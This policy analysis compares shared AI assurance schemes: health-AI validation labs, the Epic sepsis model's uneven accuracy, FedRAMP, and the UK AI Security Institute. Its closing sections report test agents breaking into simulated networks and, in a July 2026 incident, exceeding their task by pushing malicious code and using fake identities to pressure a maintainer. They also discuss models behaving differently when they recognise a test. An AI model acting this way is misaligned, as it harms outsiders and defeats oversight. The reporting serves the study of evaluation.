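This first provider was BeeKeeperAI, a software company working with two medical schools, Mount Sinai's in New York and Morehouse in Atlanta. The schools assembled patient records on heart failure. A developer could run its model on them inside BeeKeeperAI's secure platform, so the developer did not have to reveal the model and the schools did not have to hand over the records. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI collaborators open shop to validate algorithms* describes the terms. The developer paid a price that depended on the data, the time and the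 complexity of the model, and decided whether to publish the result. A simple test might take a week or two. The provider could not test a model on an individual hospital's own patients.

These terms removed most of what would have made the laboratories useful to hospitals. If developers publish only their good results, the public register will make health AI look better than it is, and a missing entry could mean either a failed test or no test at all. Developers also had little reason to come forward. When the service was announced, no model was in testing or on its way. Michael Blum, BeeKeeperAI's chief executive, said that some startups were not ready, and that for others already starting to sell, another validation "could create waves". Drug companies cannot skip a trial for that reason.

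CHAI's other early providers (Signal1, Ferrum, ALIGNMT AI and Complira) instead offer software and services that help hospitals keep track of the AI they already use. Anderson told Fierce Healthcare that CHAI had misjudged what its members wanted: they wanted help monitoring AI after deployment rather than testing it before purchase. He recalled that one of the country's best-resourced hospitals spent millions of dollars a year overseeing a handful of models. In February 2026, CHAI asked the providers to stop calling themselves certified while it rebranded the scheme, which became a broader partner program.

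Anderson's explanation fits Califf's view that the main risks appear after installation. But the change moved the cost back to the hospital, which now has to buy a monitoring service or build its own. A wealthy system may find that worthwhile, but an independent hospital that could not afford to test a model probably cannot afford a subscription either. The American Heart Association is pursuing the original idea on a smaller scale, working with the company Dandelion Health on a laboratory to validate predictive models for heart and related diseases.

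### Conflicts of interest and the government's withdrawal

The medical centres that were to host the laboratories often build AI models themselves, and CHAI's members included Google and Microsoft as well as Mayo Clinic and Johns Hopkins. A startup would have had to submit its product to a possible competitor, whose assessment might keep the product out of hospitals. Reader (2024) reported in March that startups and their investors, who were not involved in the planning, feared the laboratories would unfairly benefit the institutions running them. In May, Representative Mariannette Miller-Meeks, a Republican from Iowa, told a hearing that she saw "clear signs of attempt at regulatory capture" (Gizmodo's *Inside the AI Healthcare Coalition That the Trump Admin Hates*). Late in 2024, she and three other Republicans asked the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to withdraw its support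 (Becker's Hospital Review's *Proposal for AI regulation in healthcare draws Republican criticism*).

No one has shown that a CHAI laboratory favoured a member's product, and the laboratories did too little testing for such a case to arise. The plan still created the conflict, and CHAI's main safeguard was to require disclosures and agreements about conflicts of interest. The scheme that replaced the laboratories created another conflict, because Mount Sinai supplied test data and was also an investor in BeeKeeperAI, which earned its money from the developers it tested. CHAI itself took money from several parties. Founding health systems pledged $1.25 million, and one startup told Fierce Healthcare that some young companies shared revenue with CHAI instead of paying a membership fee.

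The Trump administration broke with CHAI publicly in October 2025, when deputy health secretary Jim O'Neill and FDA commissioner Marty Makary accused it of acting as a regulator with the government's implicit backing. Their Washington Examiner article, *Harnessing AI to make America healthy again*, pointed out that Biden appointees had sat on CHAI's board while the department was planning outside audits of health AI. Two officials had held nonvoting seats until July 2024. O'Neill and Makary wrote, "We will not force taxpayers to fund assurance labs", and also ruled out funding any other regulatory model that the department could not hold accountable. Taken literally, this would still allow a public laboratory that answered to the department. Anderson said that CHAI was neither a regulator nor a gatekeeper, but Microsoft and Amazon left the coalition soon afterwards.

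In January 2026 the FDA reduced its own role by relaxing its guidance on software that supports clinical decisions. The STAT opinion article *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now* (2026) argues that many generative tools that suggest diagnoses could now reach clinics without FDA vetting. If that is right, hospitals will have to do more of the checking themselves.

CHAI and the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, have tried to help them do so. They published joint guidance in September 2025, and CHAI followed it with detailed playbooks in May 2026. More than 150 contributors wrote the playbooks for both large medical centres and poorly funded clinics (Pennic (2026), in *Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) Launches In-Depth Governance Playbooks*). In June the Joint Commission began certifying organizations that can demonstrate sound data management, monitoring, staff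 training and efforts to reduce bias. Olsen (2026), in *Can certification help solve healthcare’s AI governance gap?*, reports that the commission's leaders designed the certificate for small rural clinics as well as major systems.

The certificate covers how a hospital manages AI and does not test any product. It could show a patient that the hospital has a procedure for catching a bad model, but a small hospital still has to find the staff and data to follow that procedure.

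### Public schemes in Britain and the EU

Britain and the European Union spend public money on testing health AI. In 2024 Britain's medicines and medical devices regulator, the MHRA, started its AI Airlock, a sandbox in which companies try out products under the regulator's supervision. In December 2024 the MHRA named five technologies for the first round, including software that predicts the course of chronic lung disease and a tool that drafts summaries of radiology reports. The regulator, the companies and health service staff work out together what evidence such products should need, for example on how often a tool produces made-up statements. Taking part does not mean a product is approved. The scheme mostly produces lessons for future rules, which may help hospitals later but are not guidance on whether to buy a product now.

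The EU's much larger scheme, TEF-Health, began in 2023 with a budget of about €60 million over five years, roughly half of it from the EU. The Charité hospital in Berlin leads the scheme, which started with 51 partners in nine countries. The partners offer developers laboratories, data and clinical settings for testing AI and robots, and charge small companies less. The scheme closely resembles the American plan, but it has the public funding that CHAI never secured.

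In both schemes, however, the customer is the developer, which applies for the test, chooses what to submit and learns the most from the outcome. Public money can free the testing body from having to please paying clients, and discounts help small firms that could not otherwise afford a test. But a hospital choosing between two sepsis alarms can compare their test results only if both developers applied and the results are public. Even then, it would not know how either product performs on its own wards.

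### One sepsis alarm in many hospitals

An alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, shows how much performance can differ between wards. In 2018, Epic Systems, the largest American supplier of electronic health records, released a sepsis prediction model that hundreds of hospitals installed. The model calculated a risk score from each patient's record and alerted staff when the score passed a set level. Epic had developed it on data from a few hospitals.

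Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published the best-known independent test, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, in 2021. They compared the model's scores with what happened to 27,697 patients over 38,455 hospital stays, about 7% of which involved sepsis. Their main measure was the area under the curve, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. Wong's team measured 0.63, below the range of 0.76 to 0.83 reported by Epic, the model's developer.

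At the alert level tested, the model flagged 33% of the hospital stays with sepsis, and only 12% of the stays it flagged involved sepsis. Out of 1,000 stays, it would have caught about 22 sepsis cases, missed about 44, and raised about 160 false alarms.

The two sides had also measured different things. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considered imprecise and of little use to doctors. A shared laboratory would have had to choose one definition of sepsis in advance and apply it to every product, as medicines regulators do with a trial's endpoint, so hospitals could at least have compared products by the same measure.

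Later studies mostly confirmed the weak result, but they also showed that a single score is a poor guide to how the model performs at a particular hospital. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three studies of the model and found a pooled score of 0.65. One of these studies covered nine hospitals in a single network, where scores ranged from 0.54, barely better than chance, to 0.72. Epic's reported figures were not always too high. Its model for predicting when patients will deteriorate scored 0.79 in independent tests, close to the 0.80 the company reported. But results for every model pooled in the review varied widely from place to place.

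In 2022 Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model that hospitals can adjust using their own past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems. The new version beat the old one at every site, and its results were in line with Epic's figures of 0.83 to 0.86. By August 2025, organizations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, although more than 100 organizations still had the original.

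| Health system | Area under the curve | Score that catches 60% of sepsis cases | Flagged patients who develop sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare, Georgia | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Ohio | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The third column matters most to a hospital setting up the alarm. If Michigan used Emory's alert level of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its cases, possibly far fewer. If Emory used Michigan's level of 14, it would overwhelm its nurses with false alarms. A central test could establish that the new version is better than the old one, which is valuable to the organizations still running the original, but it could not have shown where either hospital should set the alarm.

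The figures also give reason to doubt that leading medical centres are the right test sites. The new model did worst at the two systems that contributed data only from specialist referral hospitals, where patients are sicker and sepsis more often begins after admission. A laboratory at such a centre might have underestimated how well the model would work at an ordinary community hospital, and it could overestimate other products. Wong and colleagues also could not determine how the model performs without local adjustment, because all four systems had adjusted it first. A small hospital that installs the model as delivered therefore has little evidence of how well it will work.

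### Making local checks affordable

The usual answer to this objection is to combine a central test with a cheap check at each hospital. The central laboratory would do the difficult work once, such as defining sepsis, comparing the model with rival products and searching for groups of patients on whom it fails. Each hospital would then run the model on past records, or for a few weeks on current patients without showing staff the results, and compare its scores with what happened to the patients. The hospital could use the results to set its alert level and estimate how many alarms its nurses would face.

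In December 2025, Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies medical AI, recommended something close to the central half of this to a congressional committee. *Obermeyer Written Testimony* (2025) proposes that the FDA judge health AI by how well it predicts on unseen, representative data. He considers this clearer and quicker than the agency's current reviews, which he calls lengthy and opaque. This method would suit a sepsis alarm well. But a national sample describes an average hospital, and the nine-hospital study shows how far individual hospitals can be from that average.

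Local checks have a statistical problem that more money for each hospital would not solve. In an invented example, a small hospital has 500 admissions a year and 20 cases of sepsis, and the model catches 12 of those cases, or 60%. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 81%, so the hospital cannot tell a good alarm from a poor one. With 80 cases, the interval would still run from about 49% to 71%. Checking for bias is even harder because it splits the cases among several groups of patients. Local checks made up most of the cost in the pooling calculation, but many of them would provide very little information at the smallest hospitals.

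Small hospitals would therefore need to pool the local checks too. Wong and colleagues showed how to do this without moving patient records. Each of their four health systems ran the same analysis on its own data, and the researchers compared only the results. A public laboratory could write that analysis once, send it to 50 rural hospitals and combine the results, which would cover about 1,000 sepsis cases instead of the 20 from a single hospital. It could then report how the alarm performs in hospitals of that kind and flag any hospital whose results differed greatly from the rest. However, the four health systems had research staff to run the analysis, so rural hospitals would need visiting staff or software that can run it without research staff.

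The checks would also have to continue. During the Covid pandemic, an algorithm at Penn Medicine in Philadelphia that predicted which cancer patients were likely to die became 7 percentage points less accurate. Ravi Parikh, who led the study of the algorithm, said it failed hundreds of times to prompt doctors to talk with patients about their wishes. He said in KFF Health News' *Health Care AI, Intended To Save Money* that many institutions do not routinely monitor their products. Penn had specialists to look for the decline, and a routine check caught it.

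New American efforts are moving towards this kind of shared monitoring. In November 2026 ECRI, a patient safety nonprofit, said it would work with the FDA to track how AI devices perform in hospitals, and it is looking for hospitals to help design the method (Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026)). Several states are also setting up sandboxes for health AI while federal rules stall (Hughes's *CHAI’s CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap* (2026)). ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, advised buyers to decide how they will detect a failure and who may take a device offline. A small hospital could do the second without a laboratory's help, by naming that person in its procedures before it switches the system on.

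## One security review reused by many government agencies

Before a US government agency puts its records on a supplier's computers, someone has to check that the supplier protects them. Each agency used to do its own check of each cloud service it used, meaning software or computing power that a supplier runs and customers reach over the internet. Since 2011, under the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), a service goes through one full assessment that other agencies can then rely on. The General Services Administration (GSA), which does much of the government's buying, manages the program and calls the approach "do once, use many times".

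### How a service gets approved

Suppose a benefits agency wants to use a company's case-management software. *Cloud Security* (2024), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs for Congress, describes the traditional route to approval. The software falls into one of three levels, depending on whether a breach would do limited, serious or severe harm. Each level has a baseline, a list of the security controls the software must have. About three-quarters of agencies' approvals are at the middle level.

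The company then needs a federal agency to sponsor it, in this case the benefits agency. The company writes a plan describing its security controls and hires an accredited private assessor to test them and report the results. It adds a schedule for fixing the weaknesses the assessor found. The agency reviews the file, weighs the remaining risk and issues an "authority to operate". FedRAMP's staff also check the file before listing the service as authorized on a public website, the Marketplace.

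A second agency can start from the same file instead of waiting for a new assessment, but it has to issue its own authority to operate. From then on, the supplier regularly sends security reports, such as the results of scans for known vulnerabilities, to the agencies using the service, and the assessor periodically retests it.

### Costs, delays and reuse

| Who pays | For what | Estimated cost |
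|---|---|---|
| Supplier | The assessor, its own staff and security upgrades | $300,000 to $3.7 million per supplier |
| Sponsoring agency | Reviewing the file and resolving problems | Mostly $69,000 to $400,000 per service |
| Taxpayers, through FedRAMP | Rules, final reviews and the Marketplace | About $10 million a year |

The first two rows show rough estimates for 2020 to 2022 that suppliers and agencies gave GAO. One supplier counted only its assessor's fee of about $367,000, while a small company that reported $3 million included staff, contractors and upgrades. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, has since required agencies to report their costs, as GAO had recommended. The last figure comes from the investigative news outlet ProPublica, which reported in March 2026 that FedRAMP had roughly two dozen employees and its smallest budget in a decade.

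FedRAMP completed 144 authorizations in fiscal 2025 on a $10 million budget, or about $70,000 each, compared with roughly $15 million per drug application at the FDA. FedRAMP can spend so little because a sponsor and an assessor have usually examined the file already, so the quality of its decisions depends heavily on the quality of their reviews.

By April 2023 the program had authorized 300 services, and the 24 major federal agencies had used them 1,478 times. That is about five uses per service, including the sponsor's own, which is far fewer than the 500 buyers in the earlier pooling illustration but enough to make sharing worthwhile. The Department of Veterans Affairs put its average cost of sponsoring a service at $380,000. If we assume that four later agencies each spent a tenth of that on their own reviews, the five agencies would spend $532,000 in total instead of $1.9 million.

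Agencies approved another 350 reuses in fiscal 2025, according to FedRAMP (2025). In July 2026 FedRAMP removed the reuse figures from the public Marketplace, even though reuse is the program's purpose, so outsiders can no longer easily follow the trend.

Sponsorship has been a persistent bottleneck. Agencies told GAO that they lacked the money and staff for it, and suppliers had trouble finding a sponsor. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, wrote in 2024 that several agencies sponsored none of the services they used and left both the first review and later monitoring to others. Here too, buyers had a reason to let others go first. At the start of fiscal 2025, nearly 90 services were waiting for FedRAMP's decision, and a new supplier could expect the whole process to take two to three years. OMB requires agencies to use FedRAMP, but nine reported in late 2022 that they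 were using unauthorized services.

### Who carries the remaining risk

An agency that relies on another's review is still responsible for its own data. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2026) explains that federal law requires each agency to protect its information even when a contractor holds it. According to GSA, FedRAMP's role is to assess whether suppliers have provided enough information for agencies to use. A small agency without security specialists may therefore accept a risk it cannot judge.

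ProPublica's investigation of GCC High, Microsoft's package of email and office software for sensitive government data, shows how serious that risk can be. The Justice Department approved GCC High in early 2020 and soon deployed it. When the file reached FedRAMP that April, reviewers asked for diagrams showing how Microsoft encrypted data traveling between servers, starting with email, but never got the detail they wanted. Microsoft says it provided comprehensive documentation and that no standard for such diagrams existed.

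Agencies could use GCC High during its nearly five-year review, and the product spread across the government. In late 2024, reviewers wrote in an internal report that they had a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP authorized it anyway, largely because so many agencies already relied on it, and attached a warning for prospective users.

Microsoft had hired and paid its own assessors, as suppliers in the program do. A former reviewer told ProPublica that two of them, Coalfire and Kratos, had privately admitted to FedRAMP that they could not get the information they needed. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to share criticism privately when they were unwilling to put it in reports their clients would read. Kratos says it stands by its official assessment.

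An AI testing body would face the same pressure if institutions could use a system while its review dragged on. If the body refused approval after five years, it would have to tell them all to remove software they depend on. It could avoid this by setting a deadline after which it refuses any system whose file is still incomplete. The "insufficient evidence" finding that Kalkar and colleagues propose would do little good if the body could still approve the system afterwards, as effectively happened here.

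Agencies also monitor services inadequately after approving them. GAO examined two cloud systems at each of four agencies and found that the agencies fully monitored only three of the eight. Most had a monitoring plan but did not always review the reports suppliers sent. The sample is too small to represent the whole government, but the problem is not confined to agencies new to the program. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which had sponsored 27 services in three years, was among the three agencies GAO told to improve their cloud security practices.

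### The redesign and AI services

Congress wrote FedRAMP into law in December 2022 through the FedRAMP Authorization Act, which created a new governing board and an advisory committee and required OMB to define the program's scope and agencies' duties. The law did not protect the program's budget. Supplementary money from a pandemic relief act ran out, and the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency later cut both staff and funding.

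From December 2024, FedRAMP's final reviewers concentrated on whether agencies had enough information to judge a service's risk, and stopped trying to eliminate all risk themselves. They cleared the backlog and cut final reviews to under 30 days, not counting the supplier's preparation. FedRAMP completed 144 authorizations in fiscal 2025. It had completed 49 the year before, according to Nextgov/FCW's *GSA doubles FedRAMP authorizations compared to last year* (2025). People who have worked for FedRAMP told ProPublica that it is now little more than a rubber stamp, while GSA says that it has strengthened oversight. The output figures fit both accounts, because reviewers can speed up by dropping needless paperwork or by missing more problems.

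In March 2025 GSA announced a new process, FedRAMP 20x. A supplier uses automated checks to show that its controls work, instead of describing them in long written narratives, and shares the results in a form that agencies' software can read. FedRAMP can certify the product without an agency sponsor. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) announced a temporary route, starting in August 2026, for some suppliers on the older path that have lost their sponsors. The program had grown to 502 authorized services by spring 2026, and its director wants thousands, according to MeriTalk's *FedRAMP Hits 500 Authorized Cloud Services*.

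The accompanying rules took effect for new 20x products in July 2026. They require quarterly reports, notice of significant changes and, for some security incidents, notice within as little as 15 minutes (Davis Wright Tremaine, *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026*, 2026). More reports will not help agencies that already leave them unread, unless software or a central team reads them instead. FedRAMP planned to hire people to take over some of the agencies' monitoring, but it entered fiscal 2026 with nearly ten vacancies and a federal hiring freeze.

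FedRAMP gave AI services priority in the new process. It published the criteria in August 2025 and added OpenAI's ChatGPT to the priority list two weeks later. The second 20x pilot, which was open to these services and a few other groups, drew 14 qualifying submissions and produced its first approvals in March 2026, according to FedRAMP (2026).

FedRAMP now calls its approvals certifications and sorts them into classes. The AI search company Perplexity recently became the first to earn a full 20x certification in Class C, which is roughly the old middle level (Will, 2026, *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification*). ChatGPT and Google's Gemini for Government already had pilot certifications, and nearly 100 products, including some from Anthropic, had begun the process. FedRAMP says agencies use the pilot products widely, but that it lacks the data to show this.

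### What a security review leaves out

None of these certifications shows that an AI system gives correct answers. FedRAMP's levels reflect the harm that would follow if someone stole an agency's data, tampered with it or cut off access to it. A system can be safe from all three and still reject eligible applicants. Even if Michigan's MiDAS had run on a properly certified cloud service, its fraud accusations would have been just as wrong. Perplexity's certification gives the Department of Agriculture, one of its customers, grounds to trust the company with staff members' questions, but it isn't evidence that the cited sources support the tool's answers or that the tool suits the department's work.

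Security findings are also easier to reuse than accuracy findings. Encryption in a supplier's data centre works the same way for every customer, although each agency still has to set up its own accounts and permissions properly. An AI system's accuracy varies from place to place, as the sepsis alarm's did. Agencies could therefore reuse the supplier's documentation and security tests from a shared file with little loss, but not the accuracy results.

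The redesign also makes updates easier, which helps security more than it helps AI testing. Suppliers on the old path had to seek approval for significant changes, and the Business Software Alliance complained in 2023 that this took 4 to 12 months. Under the new approach they can make changes and notify their customers, so they can fix security weaknesses sooner. But replacing the model behind a chatbot may change its answers without affecting any security control. The agency would learn of the change from the notice, but someone would still have to retest the chatbot on the agency's work.

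### Central review of government AI

Federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their latest inventory, 445 of them "high-impact". *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes reviewing such uses for accuracy and fairness as well as security. An agency would keep a dossier on each AI system it relies on to make rules or decide cases. The dossier would record where the data came from, how often the system errs and for which groups, how it performs under adversarial testing, and how it has changed. If a supplier withheld something as a trade secret, the agency would have to state what was missing and why, and a court could judge whether the secrecy was justified.

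An update that substantially changed outcomes, such as the share of disability claims approved, would require a revised dossier, public notice and an explanation of the expected effects. Agencies would have a reason to comply, because courts would presume that the technical side of a decision was reasonable if the agency had met the audit standards and obtained independent verification. People could still challenge the decision by showing a specific flaw, such as bias that the tests had missed.

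Caputo would divide the auditing between the agencies' own units, outside government auditors such as GAO, and a central reviewer for high-impact systems. The federal AI testing centre could help set the standards. The central reviewer could be the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the part of OMB that reviews major regulations, or a new AI office in OMB. Caputo doesn't choose between them but says that either office would need technical capacity.

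Reviewing 445 high-impact uses would take about three years at FedRAMP's 2025 pace of 144 services a year, and judging a system's accuracy in a particular job probably takes longer than checking a security file. The agencies' audit units would have to do much of the groundwork, as sponsors and assessors do for FedRAMP. Small agencies would find this hard and would need staff from the central office or shared audit teams. Agencies using the same product could share the parts of the dossier that describe it. A county considering the product could also use the test results where the law required the agency to disclose them.

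Putting the reviewer inside OMB would create a conflict of interest. In April 2025 OMB directed agencies to "accelerate the Federal use of AI", so its reviewers might have to block systems that their leadership wanted agencies to use. An independent agency would offer less protection than it once did, because in June 2026 the Supreme Court overruled the precedent that had let Congress shield the heads of such agencies from being fired by the president. GAO avoids that problem because it answers to Congress, but it can only make recommendations. In 2019 it urged OMB to hold agencies accountable for using FedRAMP, and more than four years later OMB had not fully done so.

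## The UK AI Security Institute, a public laboratory without power to compel

Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models with its own staff and public funding. Developers pay it nothing, so it avoids the conflict of interest that arose when Microsoft hired the assessors of its own product. But it has no legal power over developers, so it can test a model before release only if the company agrees to share it.

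### From taskforce to the Prime Minister's office

The institute grew out of a taskforce that the British government announced in April 2023 with £100 million in initial funding. The investor Ian Hogarth became its chair, and in September it took the name Frontier AI Taskforce. That November, when Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, the government turned it into the AI Safety Institute.

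In February 2025 ministers changed "Safety" in the institute's name to "Security". Kyle (2025), then the science secretary, told a parliamentary committee the new name better reflected its focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The government also announced that the institute would not focus on bias, one of the main things a hospital or benefits office needs to know about. In July 2026 a minister in Andy Burnham's new government said the institute would move from the science department into the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, Computer Weekly reported. The move puts the institute closer to the people who can act on its findings, but also under a government that wants AI to spread through the economy.

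The AI Security Institute's budget for 2025–26 was about £66 million, roughly nine times FedRAMP's. The institute says it has over 100 technical staff and calls its funding and computing resources "substantial" without giving figures. It has had priority use of the government's research supercomputers, including Isambard-AI in Bristol, since its creation.

The institute cannot match AI companies on pay. In 2025 it advertised technical jobs at roughly £65,000 to £145,000 a year, which is high for the civil service but well below what AI companies in London offered for similar work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, nevertheless credit it with bringing top technical talent into government. Recruits get early access to the leading models and work with former OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff, which few universities can offer. Access to models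 therefore helps the institute to hire as well as to test, and it could lose staff if that access were interrupted for long.

### How a test is arranged

Under a voluntary agreement, the developer gives the institute access to a model, usually before release and sometimes with the misuse filters switched off, so that testers can see what the model could do for someone who got around them. The institute tells the developer about the weaknesses it finds, and the developer can fix them before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that these tests have identified dozens of vulnerabilities. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was one of only a handful of organizations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

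The company sets the release date, which limits the time available for testing. When the British and American institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model in late 2024, they cautioned that their time and resources had been limited. The British institute publishes some of its results in blog posts, research papers and a report on trends. Readers can use these to learn, for example, what a model can do in cybersecurity, but the institute does not approve or reject models.

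This arrangement gives the institute a reason to stay on good terms with the companies, even though they don't fund it, because a developer that dislikes a published finding could withhold its next model. There is little sign that this has made the institute timid, since in 2026 it published an embarrassing account of how an Anthropic model behaved, and Anthropic cooperated with the investigation. But outsiders cannot tell what the institute has chosen not to publish.

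### Seventeen days without new models

In September 2026 the institute lost its early access for reasons largely unrelated to its relations with developers. On September 22 Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relays a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share the models with the institute until American authorities had tested them. A senior US official defended the request by saying "they're American companies". It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model.

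The Trump administration then reversed its decision, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. The leading laboratories release a new model about every two months, so the interruption took up more than a quarter of the usual time between releases.

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, points out that the institute is not a regulator. It cannot demand a model, require a company to disclose an incident, block a release or impose a fine. If its testers consider a model dangerous and the developer disagrees, the developer decides whether to release it. The committee lists ten gaps in Britain's framework, including the lack of any independent check on companies' safety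 claims, and recommends action on each.

Plans to give the institute legal backing have stalled repeatedly. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models, and Kyle said later that year that a bill would make the voluntary testing agreements binding and put the institute at arm's length from ministers. Two years on, the committee found that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI. Westminster Brief reported that a minister, asked in May 2026 whether voluntary commitments were enough, first replied that existing regulations apply to AI at the point of use. Relying on those regulations leaves much of the responsibility with the hospitals and councils that use the systems.

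By the autumn the government's position was changing, though not towards publishing a bill. In early October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that ministers were struggling to agree on how far the rules should go. Days later the government announced plans to change legislation and create a new system for responding to AI incidents, according to *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026).

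On November 30 Prime Minister Burnham read to a parliamentary committee from a letter the institute had just sent him. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) gives the transcript. The institute warned that AI companies now use AI to build their next models, and that there is evidence this is speeding up development. It also wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham wants the G20 countries to reach an agreement on AI in 2027. The institute clearly has influence with him, but he is free to ignore its warnings.

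Legal powers would help Britain less than they would help the United States, because most of the companies concerned are based in the United States or China. Britain could make testing a condition of selling a model there. But if the American government again told developers to hold a model back, they might launch it later in Britain, and British hospitals and councils would have to wait. A condition on sales would also do little about models whose files anyone can download.

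Parliament has had its own difficulty getting access to the institute. The Business and Trade Committee complained in a letter that its request to meet in July had gone unconfirmed for almost two months, and that the institute had then proposed a date when members would be unavailable.

### Breaking into a simulated company

The institute does much of its cybersecurity testing on cyber ranges, simulated networks that imitate real ones. Testers give a model a goal, such as retrieving a protected piece of data, and the model works as an AI agent, using software tools to carry out the long task by itself. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range that imitates a small, weakly defended company. The institute has since built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cybersecurity authority. The hardest,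 Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers did not deliberately include a way to break in.

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into the network without human help in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

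The conditions favoured the attacker. The testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. Because of the error, the results don't show how often the models would have succeeded from the planned starting point. The error matters less for the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol, provided that model had the same extra access. The models succeeded in all twelve attempts, but the 95% confidence interval for their success rate extends down to 74%, and all twelve attempts were on the same network.

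Even so, in the eight months since April, models went from first beating the institute's small network to beating its hardest one. When two models beat a range every time, testers can't use it to tell which is better, or whether the next model is better than both. A public laboratory that bought a fixed set of tests in the spring would have had little use for them by Christmas, so it has to budget for building new ones continually.

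### A test that reached real people

In July 2026, agents in an AI Security Institute test went beyond their task in ten of 122 runs and took action against real people and organizations that had nothing to do with the test. The exercise, described in the institute's *Incident Report*, compared two cyber ranges by running seven models on them. The testers had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against misuse.

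| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Number of actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public open-source software project, then created fake identities and used them to press the maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but it admits that in several cases only people's vigilance prevented harm.

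The 21% is a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 behaves this way. One agent left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found and used, so the runs were not independent. Most of the actions also came from a single long effort by one agent.

The institute's own choices contributed to what happened. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task appear impossible unless the agent exceeded its limits, but agents also exceeded their limits in some runs with correct instructions. The institute had not specifically instructed the agents not to deceive people or misuse the internet. It had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider that decision quickly enough as the models improved.

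The institute was also slow to notice the behaviour, which began on July 25. Its security team discovered it on July 28, when general monitoring picked up data leaving through an anonymity network, and stopped all the runs within an hour. The institute has since decided that testers must justify internet access each time, and it is introducing monitoring that can block an agent mid-run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that open internet access is no longer standard in the institute's cyber tests. The institute also planned an independent review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

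Unlike patients in a clinical trial, the software maintainer had not agreed to take part. Any public body that tests agents therefore has to protect outsiders from its tests, and should not be the only judge of whether it has done so. The same applies to more ordinary products, such as a hospital's scheduling agent, which could cancel real appointments if a shared laboratory tested it on the live appointments system. The laboratory should instead give the agent a copy of the records and no way to send messages or change anything outside the test.

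### When a model recognizes a test

The July incident also raised the question of whether Mythos 5 had recognized that its targets were real. If a model behaves differently when it detects a likely test, its test results may be a poor guide to its behavior in use. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent oversteps its instructions in 20% of the tasks it classifies as real, but in only 2% of those it classifies as likely tests. If it recognizes nine tests out of ten, testers will measure 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%, less than a fifth of the rate users would experience.

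The test can also exaggerate the danger, because an agent that believes its victims are simulated may attack them more readily than it would attack real people. This may have happened in July, when Mythos 5's reasoning often described the people it was targeting as part of the exercise.

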